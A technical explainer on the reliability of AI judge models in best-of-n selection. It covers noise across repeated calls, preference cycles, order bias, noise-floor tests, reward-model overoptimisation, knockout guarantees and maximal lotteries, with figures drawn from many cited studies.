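Hosted judge models aren't fully repeatable even when developers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the same two answers to each of 500 prompts, in both orders and at temperature zero. Repeating the run changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Best-of-n selection doesn't benefit from this cancellation because it picks a separate winner for each prompt.

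Repeating a comparison changed the outcome more often when the contest was close. The outcome changed 43.4% of the time when the answers had tied in a separate run, compared with about 5% for the largest margins.

Some judges are also much noisier than others. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on one cloud platform. On one benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on nearly 10% on another benchmark. On the comparisons where Gemini ever changed its verdict, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

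Higher temperatures add more noise. The studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature one. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair, but the median was only 4 to 6%, so a few very unstable pairs account for much of the average. Noise varies so much between judges and between pairs that developers need to measure it on their own system.

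### How noise creates cycles

Storing the verdicts stops them from changing, but any mistakes already in the table remain. Suppose three responses have a true order, with A better than B and B better than C. The judge gets each pair right with probability p, independently of the other pairs. A cycle can arise in two ways:

- The judge gets A–B and B–C right but A–C wrong, with probability p²(1 − p).
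- The judge gets A–B and B–C wrong but A–C right, with probability p(1 − p)².

The total is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

This is 25% for a judge that guesses, 16% for one that is right 80% of the time, and 9% for one that is right 90% of the time.

The true chance of a cycle is probably lower than 16%, since A and C differ more in quality and are easier to tell apart. If the judge is right 80% of the time on A–B and on B–C, the Bradley–Terry model implies that it is right 94% of the time on A–C. The chance of a cycle is then 7.5%.

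Judge noise is more likely to leave no Condorcet winner when there are more responses. Suppose eight responses have a true order and the judge gets each pair right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Adding up each response's chance of winning all seven of its comparisons gives a 54% chance of a Condorcet winner, so 46% of the time there is none. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, only 11 of the 256 groups of eight images lacked one. Their judge's log-odds involved no random sampling, and its mistakes may have followed a consistent ranking, even if a wrong one.

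One wrong verdict can produce a flag. In the worked example for the check, C beats A, and removing D changes the winner from A to B. If the judge should have picked A over C, then A beats all the others and the flag disappears.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often real verdicts on three answers to the same instruction formed a cycle. The rate was 4 to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21 to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, depending on which models wrote the answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo's range is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The rate alone can't show whether cycles come from random errors or from genuinely cyclic preferences. A judge with independent errors that was right 91 to 96% of the time would produce GPT-4-Turbo's range, but so could a judge with some cyclic preferences.

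### What repeated calls can fix

If errors are independent from call to call, a developer can reduce them by asking K times and taking the majority. For odd K, the majority is right with probability

p_K = Σ C(K, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (K + 1)/2 to K,

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the K calls are right. The chance of a cycle among three responses then becomes p_K(1 − p_K):

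| Chance that one call is right | 1 call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 11 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 18.6% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 9.3% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

*A Nearly Optimal Algorithm for Approximate Minimum Selection with Unreliable Comparisons* (Leucci and Liu, 2018) states that the majority's chance of error shrinks exponentially with the number of calls, provided that each call is right more than half the time. But the rate depends heavily on how hard the pair is to judge. A judge that is right 60% of the time needs about 65 calls for its majority to be right 95% of the time.

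Yagubyan's estimate is much lower. On average, 11 calls were enough for the majority to match the verdict from all 50 calls with 95% probability, or 15 calls for the less stable pairs. That average includes many pairs on which the judge almost always gave the same verdict. The 11 calls also came from the same 50 that set the reference verdict, which makes agreement more likely. A majority that matches the judge's usual verdict can still be wrong.

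When the judge is usually wrong about a pair, voting over repeated calls makes the verdict less accurate. If each call is right 40% of the time, the majority of 11 calls is right about 25% of the time. If the judge makes the same mistake in every call, repeating the comparison gives no new information. Leucci and Liu mention a separate line of research on such permanent faults.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, give an example of a bias that more judge calls are unlikely to remove. They took pairs of answers with the same content and added source labels or other citation-like formatting to one of them. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 at temperature zero chose the version with the added formatting 85.8% of the time, although the right verdict was a tie.

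Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed this preference, but they also led judges to call ties between answers that people had agreed were of different quality. Zhao and colleagues got better results with two calls. The first rewrote both answers without the citation formatting but kept a record of how well each was supported, and the second compared the rewritten versions. This identified the better answer in at least 96.5% of cases.

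Some inconsistency also persists at any temperature. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) scores Qwen3-4B separately on instability within pairs and on violations of a consistent ranking. On the harder of two test sets, when the temperature was raised from 0.1 to 0.9, the instability score stayed at 0.379 and the ranking-violation score rose only from 5.95 to 5.98. If random sampling were the main cause, both scores should have risen noticeably.

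### Order bias within a pair

A judge's bias towards the response that comes first repeats from call to call, so asking again in the same order won't reveal it, but swapping the order will. Suppose the judge's log-odds of choosing x would be q = 0.3 without this bias, and the bias adds b = 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The log-odds for x are then 1.3 when x comes first and −0.7 when it comes second, so the judge tends to prefer the first response in both orders.

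Counting each answer as a vote gives a tie, which hides the judge's slight preference for x. Adding the log-odds gives 0.6, so x wins. The difference matters because judges often pick different responses in the two orders when a pair is close, as both of Chang and colleagues' Qwen judges did.

Chang and colleagues also shuffled the order of the images in 128 groups of eight and recorded how often the pick changed. When the judge saw each pair in only one order and the system counted wins, the pick changed in 48.4% of groups. A knockout was about as unstable. Asking in both orders and counting votes cut the figure to 15.6%, and all of the remaining changes came from ties for first place, which the method broke by list position. With summed log-odds, the pick never changed.

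The picks also got better. By another model's quality scores, the one-order count achieved 47.7% of the possible gain over a random choice among eight images, two-order votes achieved 56.1%, and summed log-odds with the cover rule achieved 64.2%. Nearly all groups had a Condorcet winner, so the last improvement probably came mostly from the margins rather than the cover rule.

Order bias can also distort training. Chang and colleagues' one-order method always showed the lower-numbered image in each pair first. The first image in each group of eight received an average reward of 0.625 and the last 0.376, although the numbering had nothing to do with quality. When they compared each pair in both orders and summed the log-odds, the average was 0.50 at every position.

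Some judges return only text, so a developer can't read their log-odds. Asking several times in each order and averaging the win rates is a good substitute. Suppose x wins with probability p₁ when it comes first and p₂ when it comes second. Its average win rate is above one half exactly when p₁ is greater than 1 − p₂, which is also when its two log-odds sum to more than zero. Both methods pick the same winner, though the margin can differ. Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's and GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences over both orders, with two calls per order. They found that, for stronger judges, this limited order bias better than assigning the order at random.

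Neither method cancels an order bonus that differs between the two calls. Suppose the judge leans towards x by q = 0.2 in log-odds, and coming first adds 0.5 for x but 1.1 for y. The log-odds for x are then 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 when x comes first and 0.2 − 1.1 = −0.9 when y comes first. They add up to −0.2, so y wins even though the judge leans towards x.

Random noise can remain after order bias is gone. In a small trial with answers from two models of different strength, Ayyagari found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict between runs about equally often whichever answer came first (2.86% and 2.89%). A developer therefore has to check for both order bias and random noise.

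### Testing against a noise floor

A developer who wants to know whether adding a response changes the winner more often than chance can compare it with adding nothing:

1. Choose a set of prompts, each with a field of responses and one newcomer. Use only newcomers that lost to the leading responses in a separate set of repeated comparisons.
2. Run the tournament on the original field twice, with fresh judge calls each time. The share of prompts on which the winner changes is the noise floor.
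3. Add the newcomer and run the tournament again. Count the prompts on which a different old response wins than in the first run. Count wins by the newcomer separately.
4. Subtract the noise floor from the rate in step 3, and calculate an interval for the difference by resampling whole prompts, so that all runs on a prompt stay together.

Suppose the winner changes on 60 of 500 prompts in the plain rerun and on 75 with the newcomer, and 30 prompts are in both groups. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 6.4, so chance could explain it. With 2,000 prompts and the same rates, the interval would run from about 1.3 to 4.7, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

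This simple comparison can still miss a real effect. Suppose A wins the original tournament 60% of the time and B wins 40%, and adding D changes the split to 90% and 10%. Two runs of the original field disagree 48% of the time, which is the noise floor. A run without D and a run with D disagree 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9), which is below the noise floor even though D has shifted the odds between A and B.

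Running the larger field twice as well solves this. Yorke compared different judging instructions in this way, by taking the rate of change between two set-ups and subtracting the average of their own rerun rates. In the example, two runs with D disagree 18% of the time. The average of 48% and 18% is 33%, which leaves an excess of 9 points. In general, if response i wins with probability aᵢ before the addition and bᵢ after it, the expected excess is

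½ Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)².

The excess is zero only if each response's chance of winning is the same in both fields. A positive excess doesn't show that the change was for the worse. In this example, D helped A, which was already the more frequent winner.

A comparison that isn't corrected for judge noise can exaggerate an effect. In Yorke's results, telling GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts, but that was only 6.7 percentage points more than reruns did, so about three quarters of the apparent effect was noise.

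The noise floor must also be measured over as many tries as the test, as Chang and colleagues did with their fifty near-copies. If noise changes the winner 1% of the time, at least one of fifty independent reruns will differ from the expected winner almost 40% of the time. A developer who tries ten newcomers per prompt and reports whether any of them changed the winner needs ten reruns per prompt for comparison.

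A server that returns a saved answer to a repeated question makes the noise floor look too low. Ayyagari suggests adding a short meaningless string to each call to prevent this. Hosted models can also change over time and bias the result, so the two kinds of run should alternate on the same day. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns per judge when publishing results.

Storing the old verdicts and judging only the new response's matches takes fewer judge calls than repeating every comparison. It also keeps the old verdicts fixed, so noise from rejudging them can't change the winner. But one table of verdicts is still a single noisy sample of the judge's behavior. Collecting several tables for the same set of responses shows whether the new response changes the winner in most of them or only in those where the judge made an unusual mistake.

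### Reward models and false winners

A pointwise reward model can't produce a spoiler as long as each response keeps the same score. If the scores vary from call to call, storing and reusing each response's first score keeps them fixed.

The scores can still be wrong, and picking the highest one favours responses that were scored too high. Suppose all the responses are equally good and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The winner's error is then on average 1.03 standard deviations above zero with four responses, 1.42 with eight and 1.77 with 16. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale, the highest of 16 scores is nearly 9 points too high on average, and the developer has gained nothing by sampling more responses.

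Responses usually differ in quality. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, and both are normally distributed, half of the winner's lead over the average score comes from higher true quality. With 16 responses, the winner's score is about 2.5 error standard deviations above the average, and its true quality is about 1.25 above. More samples still improve the winner's quality, but by less than its score rises.

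Drawing more samples can also make the chosen response worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in earlier work in which the quality of the chosen response first rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. Combining several reward models reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) suggests that correct answers may have higher scores on average while the scores of wrong answers vary more. The higher average usually lets a correct answer win when there are few samples, but with many, the highest score is likely to belong to a wrong answer whose score is far too high.

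For normally distributed scores, they estimate that the wrong answers catch up at about

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

samples, where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the averages differ by 2, it is about 3,000. The formula is a rough guide to scale and doesn't give the exact best number of samples.

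Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more, as the explanation requires. They also tested a rule that estimates n* from the scores alone and stops sampling at that number. The rule improved accuracy and saved computation on problems where extra samples hurt, but it didn't raise accuracy on the others.

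Hard prompts are risky even with few samples. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) considers prompts on which the model rarely writes an acceptable response. On these prompts, another bad response either leaves a bad winner in place or replaces it with one that is misjudged even more badly and happens to score higher. A perfect reward model wouldn't solve this. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives an upper bound on how far best-of-n can fall short, and part of that bound depends only on whether sampling finds good responses.

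None of these failures breaks binary expansion consistency. The reward model scores the false winner above the old winner, so the false winner wins head-to-head under those scores. A test for spoilers therefore won't detect false winners.

### What a knockout can guarantee

Pairwise judges make mistakes too, but under some conditions more computation makes a knockout as reliable as the developer likes. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, proved this for problems whose solutions are either correct or incorrect. They assume that:

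- the model writes a correct solution with some probability g above zero;
- the judge prefers the correct solution with probability at least c, which is above one half, for every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect solution;
- the results of repeated calls are independent.

With N solutions and K calls per match, the chance that the knockout returns an incorrect solution is at most

(1 − g)ᴺ + ⌈log₂ N⌉ e^(−2K(c − 0.5)²).

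The first term is the chance that no solution is correct. The second term covers the case where at least one is. The knockout can then fail only if a correct solution loses to an incorrect one in one of the roughly log₂ N rounds. If two correct solutions meet, a correct one advances whatever the judge decides.

The bound is loose. With g = 0.5, c = 0.8, eight solutions and 11 judge calls per match, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 42%. Replacing the exponential term with the exact error rate of an 11-call majority, 1.2%, lowers the bound to about 4%. The whole procedure takes 77 judge calls, plus eight calls to write the solutions.

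Chen and colleagues also show that adding solutions is enough, even with one call per match. If a share s of the solutions in a round is correct, a match has two correct solutions with probability s² and one with probability 2s(1 − s). The share in the next round is then at least

s² + 2s(1 − s)c.

If the share starts at 50% and c = 0.8, it rises to 65%, 79% and 89% over three rounds. Eight solutions therefore give at least an 89% chance of a correct answer, and 16 give almost 95%.

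The weak point is the assumption that the judge does better than chance on every pair. It fails if the judge reliably prefers even one kind of incorrect solution to a correct one, and a larger sample is more likely to include such a solution. Chen and colleagues call the assumption "somewhat restricted and non-robust".

They therefore propose a league, in which each solution plays several random opponents and the one with the highest win rate wins. A league can still pick a correct solution when the judge is consistently wrong about some pairs, as long as some correct solutions have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one. But adding up win rates makes a league more exposed to spoilers.

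The knockout's guarantee of a correct solution doesn't exclude spoilers either, because adding a losing response may still change which correct solution wins. That change is usually harmless for a mathematics problem with a single answer. But there may be no sharp line between correct and incorrect for an essay or an image, and the guarantee doesn't determine which of two acceptable responses the user gets.

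## When the preferences themselves are cyclic

Repeating comparisons and swapping the order of the responses removes many cycles, but some are not due to chance. A judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time, with a sensible reason for each verdict.

### Cycles without noise

A group can produce a cycle even if every member is consistent, as with the three voters who rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. A single judge that weighs several qualities can do the same, because the order of the responses can differ from quality to quality, just as the order of the candidates differs from voter to voter. Suppose a model writes three responses to a customer's question. A is complete and polite but long. B is the shortest, but it leaves out a detail and sounds curt. C is fairly short and the friendliest, but contains an error.

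| Quality | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

A judge that compares responses on accuracy, brevity and tone, and prefers whichever is better on at least two, can pick A over B for accuracy and tone, B over C for accuracy and brevity, and C over A for brevity and tone. This cycle arises because the judge ignores how much better one response is than another on each quality. If it scored each quality and added the scores with fixed weights, every response would have one total, and preferences based on those totals couldn't form a cycle.

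Two qualities are enough to produce a cycle if the judge relies on different ones in different pairs. Suppose it prefers the more accurate response when accuracy scores differ by at least two points out of ten, and otherwise prefers the shorter one. A scores 9 and has 300 words, B scores 8 and has 200, and C scores 7 and has 100. B beats A and C beats B on length, because the scores in each pair differ by only one point, but A beats C on accuracy because their scores differ by two.

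*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for such conflicts in language models' results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. It treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters, and searches each subject for three measures and three models that form a cycle. It concludes that cycles are widespread when the measures cover both accuracy and efficiency. Searching so many combinations finds more cycles than a judge with one fixed set of criteria would encounter.

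A language model may also have no single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model had one score per item plus random noise, and usually preferred A to B and B to C, it would prefer A to C at least as often as it preferred either A to B or B to C. The models violated this condition by more than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

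The condition rules out more than cycles, since preferences of 80%, 80% and 70% violate it without forming a cycle. Cycles also occurred. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should kill, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

In most cases, Chawla and colleagues predicted the models' choices better with a mixture of consistent rankings, as if each model used one of several rankings for each answer. They note that correlated errors could produce similar data.

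With such a mixture, more calls can make a cycle more likely. Suppose a model uses each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A two thirds of the time. With one call per pair, the verdicts form a cycle 33% of the time. This rises to 68% with a majority of 11 calls per pair, and to about 98% with 51.

### How often judges produce cycles

Xu and colleagues' cycle rates, 4 to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21 to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, come from AlpacaEval, a standard test of how well models follow instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were about twice as common when the three models that wrote the answers were of similar strength (8.5%) as when each was clearly better than the next (4.0%). GPT-3.5-Turbo had nearly the same rate in both cases, probably because it could hardly tell the answers apart. Xu and colleagues found that order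 bias contributed to the cycles but was not their only cause. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions eliminated the cycles among 20 models, but this doesn't help best-of-n, which picks a winner for each prompt.

Both judges date from 2023. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four newer judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, used four summaries of each of 200 newspaper articles. They counted a set of three summaries only if the judge gave the same verdict in both orders on all three pairs. The studies measure different things:

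| Study | Judges | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral Small 3.1 | Sets of three summaries that form a cycle | 0.8–4.1% |
| Gupta and Kumar | The same four | Documents with at least one cycle | 33–67% |
| Zarei and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Cycles among sets of three with the same verdicts in both orders | 0–1.7% |
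| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Groups of eight images with no Condorcet winner | 4.3%, 7.0% |

The first two rows describe the same verdicts. Eight summaries make 56 sets of three. If 0.8% of these sets were cyclic and the cycles were spread at random across documents, 36% of documents would contain at least one, which is close to the 33% that Gupta and Kumar found for Llama 3.1 when it judged coherence. At Mistral's rate of 4.1%, a random spread would affect about 90% of documents, but only 50% had a cycle. Mistral's cycles were therefore concentrated in fewer documents, and in the worst one 30% of the sets were cyclic.

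The low rate of cycles in Zarei and colleagues' study is partly due to their filter, which removes pairs where the judge had no firm preference. Swapping the order of the responses reversed up to 53% of verdicts, and in the worst setting only 117 of 800 sets passed the filter. Finding no cycle in 117 sets is still consistent with a true rate of about 2.5%.

For selection, a cycle matters only if it leaves no Condorcet winner. Chang and colleagues measured directly how often this happens, but their two groups of images were small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at 2.0 to 7.0% for the first group and 3.1 to 11.7% for the second.

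A developer can count all the cycles of three in a table from the numbers of wins alone, if there are no ties. Every set of three that isn't a cycle has exactly one response that beats the other two, and a response with s wins is that response in s(s − 1)/2 sets. The number of cycles among n responses is therefore

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2.

In the worked example for the check, the four responses have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 cycles. One contains A, B and C, and the other contains A, D and C.

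*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) used this count to measure how consistent a judge is within a run, and separately measured how much its rankings changed between runs. Three models ranked homeless households and emergency patients by priority. Llama always had the fewest cycles for the number of cases it ranked, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. A developer needs both measurements, since a judge can repeat the same cycle in every run.

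### What a single score can represent

Most reward models give each response one score. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that such scores can match the majority's preference on every pair if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, no set of scores can match all three results, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. If there are no cycles and no ties, one response always beats all the others (the Condorcet winner). We can give it the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest to get scores that match every comparison.

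Liu and colleagues also proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume at least three labellers (the people who compare responses for training data), each with a strict ranking of all the responses drawn at random from a Luce model. In this model, every response has a positive weight, and the labeller fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight.

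The argument is simplest with equal weights, which make every ranking equally likely. Three labellers can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. If we divide n responses into separate groups of three, the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3), which is about 0.3% for 300 responses. The chance of no cycle at all is even lower, because a cycle can also contain responses from different groups.

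The chance of a Condorcet winner also falls to zero as the number of responses, n, grows, if the weights stay within fixed bounds. With three labellers, it shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it.

With equal weights, three labellers and eight responses, the exact probability of having no Condorcet winner is 27%. Chang and colleagues' rates of 4.3% and 7.0% are far lower. Equal weights mean that labellers agree no more than by chance, but some real responses are plainly better than others. A single judge also applies much the same standard to every pair, whereas three people rank the responses independently.

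The cycles in the Luce model also depend on there being few labellers. A labeller ranks x above y with probability w_x/(w_x + w_y), where w_x and w_y are the responses' weights. If the number of responses stays fixed, the weights all differ and enough people vote, the majority will almost always prefer the response with the higher weight, and the cycles disappear. But if voters are split equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the cycle remains however many people vote. Liu and colleagues' theorem is therefore a better guide to a few people comparing a very large number of similar responses than to a judge comparing eight.

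### Training a reward model on cyclic labels

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three people and three colours. Two of the three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. If the training data include every comparison equally often, each colour wins half of its comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for training reward models, then gives all three colours the same score.

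Three people who were indifferent between the colours would produce the same scores, so the disagreement can't be inferred from the scores. In practice, chance during training leaves one colour slightly ahead. A language model trained to maximise the reward then favours that colour, although the preferences support it no more than the others.

If the majorities in the cycle differ in size, the scores can contradict most of them. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A's win rates add up to 1.3, C's to 1.0 and B's to 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks A above C and C above B, which contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs.

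This reward model would pass the leave-one-out check on every prompt because fixed scores rule out spoilers, so passing the check is not evidence that the labellers agreed.

### How the training comparisons change the ranking

A reward model's training data can also cause a spoiler effect when there is no cycle. In another of Maura-Rivero and colleagues' examples, three of five people prefer blue to red, and a reward model trained on their choices scores blue higher. Green is then added, and nobody changes their mind about red and blue. The three who prefer blue rank the colours blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue.

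| Votes for row over column | Red | Blue | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

If the training data include every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores rank the responses by total wins, so red now has the highest score. But blue still beats both red and green by 3 votes to 2, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

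The result depends on how often each pair appears. Suppose the data contain 100 comparisons of red with blue, k of red with green, and k of blue with green. Red wins 40 + k comparisons and blue wins 60 + 0.6k. Red therefore gets the higher score when k is above 50, and blue when it is below 50. A developer could reverse the ranking by collecting more comparisons with green.

The leave-one-out check can't reveal this either, because the scores are fixed after training. A developer can look for the problem by comparing how the reward model ranks each pair with how people judge that pair directly. In this example, the model scores red above blue, while most people prefer blue.

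### Error or disagreement

A flag caused by a cycle can mean that the judge made a mistake or that there is no single best response. A better judge would make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't remove a real conflict between people's preferences or between the qualities being judged.

Cycles are easiest to interpret when the question has a known answer. City populations have one true order, so a cycle must contain an error. Chawla and colleagues found that such errors clustered around particular items. The mixture of rankings that best fitted DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among 50 American cities in two rankings, but 41st in the main one. Errors like this can persist however many times the calls are repeated, so a persistent cycle isn't necessarily a real disagreement.

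People disagree on moral questions. In the runaway-car dilemmas, 59% of human choices fitted a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, and 26% fitted one that protects high-status people such as doctors and executives. A model that learned from many people may reproduce such a split, but it may also mix values in a way that no person would. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models on choices between moral principles, such as loyalty and respect for sacred places. The models' answers often fitted no single ranking, whereas recent research found that people's moral judgements formed consistent rankings once the analysis allowed for random variation.

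Judging each quality separately can help tell error from disagreement between qualities. In the customer's question, accuracy, brevity and tone each give a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the judge combines them. The developer can then decide how much each quality should count. A cycle within a single quality is more likely to be an error, though a quality such as coherence may itself have several aspects. Gupta and Kumar's judges assessed one quality at a time and still produced cycles. Reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove those cycles did not reliably bring the results closer to human rankings, and Gupta and Kumar concluded that the cycles were mostly scattered noise.

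Developers who think the cycles are errors can remove them from a judge's training data. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 models and used its verdicts as training data for a smaller judge. Wherever the verdicts formed a cycle, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that contradicted that ranking. This removed about 20% of the data.

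The share of answers in cycles fell from 64.3% to 50.5%. These rates can't be compared with those for sets of three, because one long cycle can include many answers and ties can help complete a cycle. For example, if A beats B and both tie with C, all three count as being in a cycle.

The judge's agreement with people rose by only 0.6%, so the cleaned data made it more consistent but hardly more accurate. Yu and colleagues report that people agreed with one another as little as 65.7% of the time on such comparisons, which left limited room for improvement. If some of the cycles reflected real disagreement, the cleaning also removed legitimate opinions.

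### Choosing by lottery

If there really is no best response, a system can choose at random with carefully set chances. A maximal lottery gives each response x a probability p(x) such that, against every response y,

Σ p(x) m(x, y) ≥ 0,

where m(x, y) is the margin of x over y and m(x, x) is zero. On average, no response beats the lottery. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of one. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 3, then A and B each get 46% and C gets 8%.

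Adding a response doesn't change the lottery if the new response loses on average to responses drawn from it. In the worked example for the check, D loses to A and B by 1 and beats C by 1. Counting wins made D a spoiler, but adding D leaves the lottery unchanged, so D is never picked.

The impossibility theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance, but a lottery can still have some spoiler effects, because a newcomer can reduce the chances of a response that beats it. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle with margins of 1, so each has a one-third chance of being picked. D then joins, losing to A by 10 but beating B by 9 and C by 3. A's chance falls to 21% and B's to zero, while C's rises to 71% and D gets 7%.

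Developers can also train a language model towards such a lottery. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, two models each try to generate the response that people would prefer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this approximates a maximal lottery. Liu and colleagues proved that the ideal solution always gives the same response if there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise spreads its choices over at least three responses.

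A lottery makes sense when people disagree and no option has a better claim than the others. It is a poor remedy for judging mistakes. If C is in the cycle only because the judge overlooked an error in it, the lottery may still give C to some users.

### Models that represent cycles

A judge that reads both responses can represent any cycle, but needs 56 calls to compare eight responses in both orders. The General Preference Model needs only one pass per response. It turns each response into a vector (a list of numbers) and calculates the preference between two responses from their vectors. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle and beats any other less than half a turn clockwise from it, so three evenly spaced points form a cycle.

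In this version, no response can beat all three. Such a response would need all of them within half a turn clockwise, but points that close together form a ranking rather than a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that vectors with more dimensions can represent such a response for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle for which they can't.

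Their solution is to add an ordinary reward score r to the calculation:

s(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + c(x, y),

where c(x, y) is the part calculated from the vectors, and swapping x and y reverses its sign. If s(x, y) is positive, x beats y. A response with a high enough reward score can now beat every member of a cycle, while the vectors still determine the results within it.

With one small base model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23%. The modest gain fits the low cycle rates found in the studies of newer judges. Huang and colleagues' model reveals a conflict that a single score would hide, but the developer still has to decide which response to return.

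## Choosing a selection rule

Selection rules differ in how many judge calls they need, and the rules that need the most calls don't always pick the best responses. How many calls a developer should use also depends on how much harm a spoiler could do.

### Cost and quality with eight responses

The table compares judging methods in Chang and colleagues' best-of-eight experiment, in which Qwen3-VL-8B judged 256 groups of generated images. The third column gives the share of the possible gain over a random pick that each method achieved, measured by another model's quality scores. The last column is based on a different set of images, nine per prompt, that people had rated.

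| Method | Judge calls for eight images | Share of possible gain | Share by human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 8 | 43.1% | 31.0% |
| One listwise call | 1 | 47.5% | 27.6% |
| Listwise, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| Knockout, one order per pair | 7 | 48.7% | 29.8% |
| Three shuffled knockouts | 21 | 50.1% | 30.4% |
| Count of wins, one order per pair | 28 | 47.7% | 30.7% |
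| Count of wins, votes from both orders | 56 | 56.1% | 35.1% |
| Cover rule, log-odds from both orders | 56 | 64.2% | 38.0% |

Comparing every pair in one order takes 28 calls and does no better than a seven-call knockout. Comparing each pair in both orders, adding the log-odds, and picking the response with the most wins gives 62.7%. The cover rule adds only 1.5 points, and that gain comes from its tie-break, since removing covered responses and breaking ties at random gives 62.4%. Most of the advantage comes from how the judge compares each pair, so a developer can get it with almost any rule that uses the full table of comparisons.

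The size of that advantage is uncertain. In these 256 groups, the cover rule with log-odds beat two-order votes by 8.1 points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 13.4. In an earlier set of 128 groups, the gap was at most about 3 points, which chance could explain.

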